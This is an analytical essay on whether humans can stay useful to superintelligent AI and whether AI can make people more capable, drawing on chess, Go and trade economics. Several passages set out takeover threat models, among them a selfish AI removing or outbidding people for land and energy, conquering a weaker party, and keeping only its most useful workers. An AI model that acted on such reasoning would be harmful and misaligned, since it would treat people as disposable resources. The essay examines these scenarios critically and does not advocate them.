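# Can humans stay useful to advanced AI, and can AI help humans improve themselves?

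## What it means to be useful to an AI, and what counts as self-improvement

Artificial intelligence (AI) now outperforms skilled people at a growing share of their work, and several companies aim to build systems that outperform them at nearly all of it. This raises two questions. The first is whether people can still add anything to what such systems do, and whether they need to. The second is whether these systems can make people more capable, rather than only doing their work for them.

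Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the hope that people could survive by staying useful to a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if developers rush to build it, people will survive only if they "stay useful to the AI" or if the AI cares about them in particular. They argue that a superintelligence could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy that people take up, and they think it is unlikely to care about people in particular.

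The choice between usefulness and care is a good starting point, but it omits two other ways people might survive alongside advanced AI. The first is that people could do enough damage to deter an attack. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model in which this ability gives humans leverage in its own right. Mohseni expects the leverage to fade because it depends on the size of the damage relative to what the AI can produce, and the AI's output keeps growing. The second is that an AI might want nothing people have, and so leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this possibility but points out that an AI could harm people without any hostility, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The choice between usefulness and care therefore holds best for an AI that people can no longer hurt much and whose goals can always absorb more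 resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be like that. Someone who doubts it can reject their argument without assuming that an AI would need people or care about them.

### Useful to whom, and for what

You are useful to an AI if you help it pursue its goals better than it could without you. This assumes that the AI has goals of its own. Mohseni sets a fairly low bar for that, requiring only that the system reliably act as if it pursued goals, whatever happens inside it.

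If AI stays a tool, people's bargain is with whoever controls it, and those owners may need other people's work or may care about them. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the reason to worry that owners will need that work less. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people can do, given enough computing power. An owner who can buy data centers that do a job has less need to pay a person to do it.

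A person who is useful to a business's owners may not be useful to an AI. Some hotel guests will pay extra for a human waiter, so the waiter is useful to the hotel's owners even if AI does the rest of the work. An AI pursuing its own ends would have no reason to keep the waiter unless it wanted the guests' money.

Most obviously, people could supply mental or physical labour, which need not be impressive. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues that a very weak party can still have skills worth trading for, such as mending or keeping watch in places the stronger party finds hard to reach. People can also supply information, both what they know and what an observer could learn by studying them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, that an AI interested in this information could keep preserved brains or a digital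 file instead of living people.

Humans can also be useful by checking work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes them as "verifiers of last resort". Unverified work can leave someone with a liability, so a person who can vouch for it has value. According to the paper, checking requires more and more skill, until only a shrinking group of top experts can do it. People are also needed for upkeep. Somebody has to run the power stations and chip factories and replace broken parts in data centers, which gives people leverage until robots can run the whole supply chain.

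Human permission, such as a regulator's approval or a landowner's signature, is valuable to an AI or its owner only while acting without it has consequences. Mohseni makes the same point about law in general, arguing that once people have no leverage left, their legal protection depends on who enforces it and whether that enforcer cares about them.

The last item is staying out of the way. Grace notes that even a creature with no skills can add value by moving aside, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. This is true if the alternative is someone who resists. But stepping aside adds nothing compared with that person not existing, so it is hardly usefulness by the definition above. It is closer to having the power to cause the AI trouble and agreeing not to use it.

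None of these is the same as being valued for one's own sake. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chickens, which are useful because people have no more efficient way to get eggs. Factory farms keep them in dreadful conditions because that yields the most eggs for the money, and any pressure to treat them better comes from people who care about chickens. Being useful can keep a population alive while doing very little for its members. People's care can also protect animals that do no work, as it does for many of the remaining horses.

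### What a person's help is worth

Economists have four terms that keep this discussion straight, and a dental practice can illustrate all of them.

- Absolute advantage is the ability to produce something with fewer resources than someone else. A dentist who does in half an hour the paperwork that takes the receptionist an hour has an absolute advantage in paperwork.
- Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. If the dentist could have earned $150 from a filling in that half hour, the paperwork costs the practice $150.
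- Comparative advantage lies with whoever gives up less to produce the thing. The receptionist's hour would otherwise have brought in $20, so the receptionist has the comparative advantage in paperwork, in spite of being slower.
- Marginal contribution is the difference that one more unit makes. A second receptionist, hired when the first already handles all the paperwork, adds close to nothing.

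Much optimism about work rests on comparative advantage. A dentist who is better at reception work than the receptionist still employs one, and people may similarly keep jobs that AI could do better. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI can specialize and trade because people are far from perfect substitutes for AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle shows who should do which task to maximize total output, but does not guarantee that wages will cover what a person needs.

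An AI might depend completely on human labour even if each person's marginal contribution is small. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. People keep the gains from being needed only if they control the supply together or have something nobody else can offer.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people at all gains from their help only if the help adds more to its output than it loses by giving them a share of its resources. Let $\theta$ be the AI's independence, meaning its output per unit of resources without human help as a fraction of its output with that help. If $\theta$ is 0.7, an AI that keeps everything and works alone produces 70 percent of the maximum. If it gives people a share $x$ of the resources in return for their help, it produces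 $1-x$ of the maximum. It therefore gains from the deal only while $x$ is below 30 percent, or in general below $1-\theta$.

Now suppose people need 20 percent of all resources to keep working and to live as well as they did before AI. Then a deal that suits both sides exists. But if the AI improves until $\theta$ is 0.9, it will give up at most 10 percent, and no such deal exists, even though people still contribute something.

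The AI's raw power doesn't affect this calculation, because doubling its output doubles both what it makes alone and what it makes with help. The result depends on how well the AI manages without people and how much people need. New technology can reduce the share people need to live well by helping them get more out of each acre or kilowatt.

Mohseni's standard is that people live as well as they did before AI, not just that they survive. Even if a deal could meet that standard, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would only have to pay people enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have had without a deal, whichever is more. Either amount can be less than they had before AI.

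### Performing better and becoming better

The second topic, self-improvement, needs a distinction that Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) drew in *Partners in Cognition*. They separated effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with the machine, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example that playing the piano more rhythmically with a metronome differs from having become a more rhythmical player.

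Here, assisted performance means how well someone does a task while using AI, and retained ability means how well they do it once the AI is gone. High assisted performance is weak evidence of retained ability. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) compares this to cramming, where a student does well on a test but soon forgets the material. It cites a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI assistant, but the gains shrank once the assistant was gone.

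The gains people make with AI do not always disappear when they stop using it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment, gave some participants an AI assistant for a task, then asked all participants follow-up questions without it. Among participants with less education, those who had used the assistant did modestly better on the follow-up than those who had not, and there was no sign of harm at either level of education. The follow-up measured only short-run performance, so it cannot show that anyone acquired a lasting skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, also reports that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through letting a machine do the work, is possible, but the fact that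 someone uses AI is not enough to show that it has happened.

Human enhancement is a stronger notion. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, define it as a technological intervention that improves someone's functioning beyond what is normal, or gives them a capability that normal people lack. To distinguish enhancements from useful tools, they require the intervention to change how the person's own body or mind works. A calculator doesn't qualify because it does the multiplication for its user, who is no better at arithmetic afterwards. They use the wider term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes how the person's own body or mind works.

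In most of the cases that follow, whether a person's functioning has changed matters more than whether it exceeds the normal range. A struggling pupil whom an AI tutor brings up to the class average has changed in the relevant sense, because the pupil keeps the new ability, even though it is not above normal.

Philosophers have used a 2016 Go match to ask whether a very good AI tool makes a person more intelligent or only makes them behave as if they were. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. An employee of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, placed its stones on the board. If he had secretly received the moves through an earpiece, he would have looked to spectators like the best player alive. Yet it seems odd to say that his ability at Go would have improved, and odder to give him credit for the wins. On this view, he would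 have behaved more intelligently without becoming more intelligent.

In the best-known reply, *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so they conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) says it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of ourselves and our tools.

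Clark and Chalmers also anticipate the objection that our real abilities are the ones we carry with us. They answer that a tool is part of its owner's equipment if it is reliably there when needed, and that an occasional breakdown doesn't disqualify it, just as sleep doesn't disqualify the brain. The man at the Go board would probably fail even this test, since he had AlphaGo for a single match and contributed nothing to its choices. A writer who works with an AI all day, arguing with it and reworking what it produces, has a better claim that the AI is part of their equipment.

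The reply may well be right about minds, but it does not help people stay useful. When we measure what a person adds to an AI, counting the AI's abilities as the person's own counts them twice. AlphaGo and the man who placed its stones on the board were together a magnificent Go player, but the play would have been just as good with a robotic arm in his place.

### Three questions for every case

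The same three questions apply whether the case is a chess player, a doctor or an oil state.

1. Does the result get better when a human is added?
2. Is what the human adds worth more than the human's upkeep and the resources the human occupies?
3. Can the person do more once the AI is gone?

Testing whether a person is useful to an AI requires comparing the two working together with the AI working alone. If a radiologist reads scans better with AI than without it, that shows only that the AI helps the radiologist. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that called for a decision. Adding AI tended to help where people were better than the AI to begin with, which becomes less common as AI improves.

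Individual results also differ widely from the average. In one evaluation of AI agents that Riva and colleagues describe, workers in the top quarter for skill beat the agent alone in 74 percent of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27 percent. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the evaluators estimated skill from the same results.

The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. When $\theta$ is 0.9 in the example above, people improve the result but still cost more than they bring in. The third question is independent of both, since someone can learn a great deal from an AI without being useful to it.

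The two topics meet in the proposal to improve people if they are falling behind AI. Erler and Müller attribute a version of this reasoning to Elon Musk, who they say believes that continuing progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they merge with it, for instance through brain implants. They add that it remains unclear how this is supposed to happen. The proposal is also demanding, because to stay useful, people have to become better at something the AI still lacks and keep doing so while the AI improves too.

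Ordinary use of AI can weaken human abilities instead of improving them. Riva and colleagues warn that a team of people and AI may perform better while the people become less able to supervise or replace the AI. People might stay useful partly by checking AI's work, so using AI to perform better now could make them less useful later.

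## Chess and Go players with superhuman programs

Chess and Go are a good first case because programs overtook the best human players years ago, and players have left full records of their games from before and after. Each game also has a definite result, which makes it easier to tell whether a person changed the outcome.

### When people still improved on the program

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. He then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player decides what to play after consulting an engine, a program that searches through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. He hoped for games without blunders, with the engine doing the calculation and the human providing the strategy.

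Kasparov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov. Both had the same software and an hour per game, and they tied 3–3. The event continued for some years, and Viswanathan Anand won it three times in a row, starting in 1999. These matches pitted one grandmaster with an engine against another, so they did not test whether a grandmaster with an engine played better than the engine alone.

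The freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 were a better test. Anyone could enter over the internet, alone or in a team, with whatever computers and advice they could get. (The "freestyle" world title that Magnus Carlsen won in 2026, as FIDE (2026) reported, is for a different game, in which players get no help and the pieces start in shuffled positions.) The first tournament was won by ZackS, a team of two Americans, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, who were amateurs at chess but experts in chess software. Many people had expected grandmasters with engines to dominate. Teams of humans and computers, nicknamed centaurs, also finished ahead of programs playing alone.

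So for a while, a human improved the result. The amateurs' victory suggests that chess skill was only part of what made a human useful. It also helped to know which engine to trust in which kind of position, and which lines to have the computer analyze for another hour. Hardware mattered too, since an entry from the United Arab Emirates won the second tournament using Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine.

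The advantage shrank as engines improved. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, doubted that centaurs had any major advantage over engines alone. But in 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a team with a good operator could beat the strongest machine. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third, though one tournament is weak evidence. If Cowen was about right, people could still improve on chess programs' play for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a program first beat the world champion.

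### The draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players send each other their moves and have days to choose each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so its world championship is now the main contest in which people work with engines and have plenty of time to think. In the final that began in 2020, each player had 50 days for every ten moves.

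CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has published the number of wins and draws in the first 32 finals. Some of its percentages are wrong, so the shares below are calculated from the counts. The figures for the 33rd final come from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), written by the ICCF official who runs the championship.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share of draws |
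|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 17th | 2002–07 | 136 | 77 | 56.6% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

Draws were already becoming more common by the 10th final, before engines could have had much effect. But the steepest rise came later, between the 17th and 30th finals.

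Wins have become even rarer than the last few rows suggest. In the 32nd final, Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of his 16 games and drew the other three. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 (96.7 percent) were draws.

All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the tournament. The other sixteen finalists drew all 120 games they played among themselves. The ten with a win against Dronov shared the title. The remaining six had only drawn with him, presumably because they had finished their games before he died.

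The 34th final seems to be going the same way. In the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) wrote in August that 54 percent of the final's games had finished, all in draws. The final began with 15 players because the organizers could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. But entries for the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, so players have not lost interest in general.

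The draws don't establish that the human finalists contribute nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well, in which case two excellent teams will draw whether the good moves come from the engine, the person or both. Suppose that an engine playing alone would lose one game in ten at this level, and that a careful human prevents the loss. If every finalist is careful, all the games will end in draws and the results won't show that the humans helped.

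The deeper problem is that every finalist has been a human with an engine, never an engine alone. The obvious experiment would be to enter an engine by itself on good hardware. If it also drew all its games, we could say that the people were adding nothing to the results.

The draws limit how much one finalist's skill matters compared with another's. The sixteen players who completed the 33rd final all contributed enough to draw their games with each other, and no difference in talent, effort or equipment changed a result.

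A person can also make the results worse. Bock was allowed to use engines like everyone else and still lost 13 games. Poor hardware might explain some of that, but it's hard to believe a modern engine playing alone on an ordinary computer would have done so badly.

### Jon Edwards's case for the human

The American Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, makes the best case that people still matter, though he also acknowledges the evidence against it. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) says that his new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are weakest at long-term planning in positions where the pawns are locked together and neither side has forcing moves. He argues that in these positions a person should study how grandmasters have handled similar structures, form a plan and test it with the engine.

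His win against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, described in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), is a good example. For move 21, a well-known opening book gave only castling. Engines of the time also rated it highly, because White comes out a pawn ahead. But White can't win with the extra pawn. Each side is left with a queen and one bishop, and the bishops move on opposite colors. Black can draw by blockading the dark squares, which White's bishop can't reach.

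Edwards instead offered to exchange a pair of rooks, which led to a different ending, with a rook and a bishop on each side. That ending was winning, but the win was so distant that Black resigned only on move 77. An engine of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead, up to its "horizon", and then estimated who was better, largely by features such as an extra pawn. Anything beyond the horizon could affect its choice of move only through that estimate. Edwards could see in general terms, without calculating 56 moves, that one ending was a dead draw and the other wasn't.

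In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move on move 12 that engines had rejected because it seems to lose a knight. If Black traps the knight, White eventually has a winning bishop sacrifice. Edwards reports that an engine would reject the move even after days of analysis, but confirmed that White was winning when he started it from the position after the sacrifice. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about that sacrifice. Anand, by then a former world champion, reached the same position a month after the game ended and played a different move.

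These games are persuasive evidence that the human helped by telling the engine where to look. They are weaker evidence that only a human could do this, because someone could write a program to return to moves it had rejected and search again from positions further along. Edwards also chose the games himself, and a player's best ideas don't show how often overruling the engine would have been a mistake.

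The timing of the wins against Cruzado Duenas and Lobanov matters even more. Edwards places them before engines built on neural networks, and says that "everything has changed" since. In his example from the world final itself, a game against Sergey Osipov, he planned to induce Black to advance one pawn, lure another pawn all the way down the board, and then line up his rooks for an attack that Black could not stop. It took 37 moves of maneuvering to get the second pawn to advance one step. The next step would have taken more than 50, and a chess game is a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards tried another route and drew, though his original plan may well have reached further ahead than the engine could calculate.

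Edwards won two of his sixteen games in that final, and he says one of those wins came from a clerical error. Three other players also finished with two wins and fourteen draws, so a tiebreak that gives more credit for beating someone who finishes higher decided the title. All four had beaten Bock, so the tiebreak depended on their other wins. Edwards's was against a player who finished with 8 points, while the other three had beaten players who finished with 7½. That gave him a tiebreak score of 68.25 against their 68. He calls himself very lucky, which seems fair.

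Edwards relied on the engine much more openly as Black. He writes that in three of those games the computer "was permitted to find the draw", because his opponents had chosen lines in which it could easily do so.

Edwards also argues that success requires powerful computers. He points out that Russian players, cut off from high-performance computing by sanctions, had just finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. If the sanctions explain that result, it is evidence that hardware matters, since the players' own ability to plan had not declined. But three of the ten players who shared the next world title were Russian. Perhaps better hardware helps to beat weaker opponents, while almost any decent setup is now enough to draw at the top.

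Some people say they could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running an engine on a laptop. Edwards replies that they should prove it, which is a reasonable challenge but doesn't settle the question. Humans probably added something to correspondence chess until well into the 2010s. It's uncertain whether they still do, but their contribution can't be large if it almost never wins a game.

### Changing the game so that players can matter

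Correspondence chess organizers have been looking for ways to get decisive results again. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98 percent of games in many tournaments are draws. It describes an event that began in November 2025, with 13 strong players and 78 games, to test a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0. A draw can score 3–1 if one side ends with more material, and otherwise scores 2–2. The system is meant to separate players who would tie under the ordinary rules.

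In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Jef Kaan mentions another trial, a tournament with preset openings like those engine championships use. He says that without preset openings, all the games would be draws.

The simplest remedy would be to ban engines. Members of the federation's rules committee discussed a separate division without them, but the idea did not win majority support, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. Such a ban would be hard to enforce on people playing from home. A reader of Nickel's article went further, concluding that correspondence chess is no longer necessary because an engine championship does the same thing without human players.

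That is true if the purpose is good moves. Anyone who wanted only the moves would also have to count the human's time and effort. Edwards spent more than a decade reaching the final, then two years playing it, with two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. Even if he sometimes improved on his engines, more computing would probably have brought a similar improvement with less effort.

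But most chess was never played to supply anyone with good moves. In December 2026 Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov were playing for the world title in Geneva, across a board and without engines. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) describes that game as the match's most error-ridden and most enthralling. Sindarov missed several chances for a third win, and the game was drawn. People value the match because two humans are playing it. The players are therefore useful to their audience, as the human waiter is to some hotel guests, but not to a chess engine.

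### What Go professionals learned

The evidence on players' own ability is much more encouraging. The largest study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and compared play before and after 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The moves came from official games, where players aren't allowed to consult a program, so the study measures the ability they retain without one, except where somebody cheated.

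To judge a human's move, the researchers had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose a move in the same position. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human's move is 100 minus the difference between these chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the human's gives 49 percent, the human's move scores 97.

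The quality of play stayed comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers adjusted for who was playing, so stronger players entering the profession do not fully explain the rise.

One measure of a game's novelty is how early its sequence of moves departs from every previously recorded game. Because the records keep growing, one would expect this departure to come later over time, and for decades it did. After superhuman programs arrived, players began to depart from known sequences earlier.

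A regression connects the two measures:

$$\text{quality} = \beta_1\,\text{after} + \beta_2\,\text{novel} + \beta_3\,(\text{after}\times\text{novel}) + \text{controls}$$

Here "after" is 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 otherwise, and "novel" is 1 for the move that first made the game differ from all earlier recorded games. The regression controls for the player and for how far into the game the move came. The estimates are $\beta_1 = 0.60$, $\beta_2 = -0.61$ and $\beta_3 = 0.52$. Before AI, a novel move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a comparable familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, so the penalty for novelty shrank to less than 0.1.

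The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. By KataGo's estimates, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move over 30 moves adds roughly 18 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved, though in practice the opponents were improving too.

Shin and colleagues tested in five ways whether professionals had improved only by memorizing the programs' openings. In one test, they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, though players could hardly have been reciting them, since 99 percent of games have left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also improved their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorized sequence would break off.

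The remaining two tests concerned novelty. One found that players were leaving known sequences earlier even when the new move was not the one KataGo would have chosen. For the other, the researchers had the program play 600,000 moves against itself and added them to the records as if they dated from just before AlphaGo. The trend hardly changed, although many "novel" moves should have stopped counting as novel if players had been copying new ideas from their home computers.

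Together these tests make pure memorization very unlikely, but they are less good at excluding partial memorization. A Go player can memorize a pattern for one corner and use it in a whole-board position that has never occurred before. Another program may have recommended a move that differs from KataGo's first choice. And 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, probably a small part of what professionals look at with their programs. The paper claims only that memorization cannot be the sole explanation, and it leaves open whether playing new moves caused the better play or merely accompanied it.

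Still, much of the skill in a board game is knowing many good patterns and when they apply. If players learned patterns from a program and now use them correctly in unfamiliar positions without its help, they have become better at Go.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between January 2014 and March 2020. The players improved after open-source programs such as Leela Zero became available in October 2017, not after AlphaGo's games began in March 2016. AlphaGo's games showed players only its moves, while the open-source programs also showed the estimated chance of winning after any move and how the program would answer each alternative. The paper concludes that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions. That may be right, but the open-source programs also gave every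 professional a practice partner at home that was always available, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Some delay between AlphaGo's games and any improvement would be natural in any case.

The 2020 study also addressed cheating, and its measure detected a real case of a professional using a program during a match. Cheating became easier as more games moved online during the pandemic, which could have inflated the quality of play in the last years of the data. But cheating during the pandemic can't explain an improvement that began well before 2020.

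Games can become more novel without becoming more varied. The novelty measure records how soon a game leaves the known sequences, not how much players differ from one another. Professionals who all study with the same few programs could abandon the old openings and still become more alike. Edwards describes something like this among correspondence players, most of whom have dropped every opening that engines rate as inferior. He avoids his own favorite defense, the Kan Sicilian, because it now risks a loss.

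### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract a program's ideas directly and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Because it didn't learn from human games, its play might reflect ideas that people don't have.

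At each layer of its neural network, AlphaZero represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find a direction $v$, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had also searched. Let $z_t^+$ be the numbers for the position $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those for the worse one. They then solved

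$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The constraint requires the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept at every step. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values in $v$ favors a direction that uses few of the numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality reverses.

This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because positions from human games could describe them as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games.

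Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the world list. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would have played.

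All four grandmasters improved. The published percentages correspond to a rise from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12 for the first, from 4 to 7 for the second and from 3 to 5 for the third. The fourth had 16 puzzles in each round and went from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero attacks a knight with a bishop, lets Black chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square where a human would have put the bishop immediately. The seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster had played the natural bishop move and called AlphaZero's alternative clever after seeing it. The grandmaster solved none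 of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

The grandmasters did not pick up another concept, which involved playing for space and active pieces instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because of a reply that AlphaZero evaluated as harmless. In other cases players mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters have rules of thumb that AlphaZero never acquired, such as getting the king to safety early, and that these are hard to set aside.

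This is a promising result from a very small experiment. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The puzzles differed in difficulty between rounds, and no comparison group of grandmasters spent the same time studying ordinary positions. The researchers did make that comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the selected positions than from random ones, but people may not learn as networks do. They also didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them. The Go study can't isolate what any player learned, but it covers thousands of real games over several years.

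So people can learn from programs that are far better than they are, and keep what they learn. Today's professionals are better at Go than those of 2015, but this hasn't made them useful to the programs. In the games that the 2020 Go study examined, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. A professional who overruled the program would therefore usually make its play worse, unless they could tell which of its moves were mistakes.

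## Horses, ants and the argument that a stronger party gains from trade

A Go professional has little to offer a Go program, because the only job is choosing moves, and the program does that better. An economy has many jobs, and a party that is worse at all of them can still be worth trading with, as the economist David Ricardo showed in 1817. Some people therefore expect that even a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to keep people around.

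### Ricardo's theorem

Yudkowsky, who thinks the theorem gives people no such protection, explains it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. Each country wants 30 of each. Working alone, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in total. Sylvania needs 30 hours for the hot dogs and 20 for the buns, or 50 in total.

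Now suppose Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour while Sylvania saves five.

Both countries gain from trade because their opportunity costs differ. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. At any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as the 2 used in the example, Sylvania gains by selling hot dogs and Freedonia gains by buying them. Even if Sylvania were a hundred times slower at everything, some price would still suit both, as long as the two ratios differed.

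Yudkowsky objects that the theorem takes Sylvania's existence for granted. It assumes Sylvania has 50 hours of labor available, whether or not its workers produce enough to cover the cost of their food.

The theorem also compares trade only with isolation, and a much stronger party has other options. Suppose the hours in the table are hours of kitchen time, and Freedonia has enough cooks to run Sylvania's kitchens as well as its own. Sylvania spends 45 hours making hot dogs and sends 15 of them to Freedonia. In the same 45 hours, Freedonia's cooks could make 75 and keep them all. Freedonia would therefore gain more by conquering Sylvania than by trading with it, although trade is still better than isolation. A real country might not have the spare cooks, but an AI could run more copies of itself wherever it had chips and power.

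Finally, the theorem assumes that dealing with the other side takes almost no time or effort. Freedonia saves only one hour by trading, so if it takes more than an hour to agree on terms, count the hot dogs and throw out the bad ones, Freedonia is better off making its own.

### When a selfish stronger party keeps the weaker one

Together these assumptions give a condition. Let $v$ be the value to the stronger party of what the weaker one produces, $c$ the cost of dealing with it, and $r$ the value the stronger party could get from the land, energy and materials that the weaker one occupies or uses up. A stronger party that cares only about its own goals, and can take those resources for free, keeps the weaker one only if

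$$v - c > r.$$

Imagine an AI that relies on a town to look after a data center. The town's work is worth $500 million a year to the AI, and the AI spends $100 million a year instructing the workers and correcting their mistakes. It keeps the town because the remaining $400 million is more than the $300 million a year it could make by using the town's land, power and supplies for something else.

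A few years later, the AI finds a better use for the land and power, which would earn it $450 million a year. The town's work is still worth $500 million, but the AI would now do better without the town.

Taking the resources is rarely free. If removing the townspeople would cost the equivalent of $80 million a year in fighting and damage, the AI would gain only $370 million. The town would then be safe again, partly because of its work and partly because of the trouble it could cause.

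The AI could also apply the test to each part of the town separately. It might keep the 50 best technicians and nobody else.

### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by machines. A horse could pull a plow as well in 1950 as in 1910, but once tractors and trucks did the same work for less, most horses' work was no longer worth their feed and stabling.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910. Commonly quoted American figures show a slightly smaller fall, from about 20 million to a low of about 4.5 million in 1959, after which the population recovered to more than 6 million. Some horses were still useful for farm work, sport and riding, and others had owners who were fond of them.

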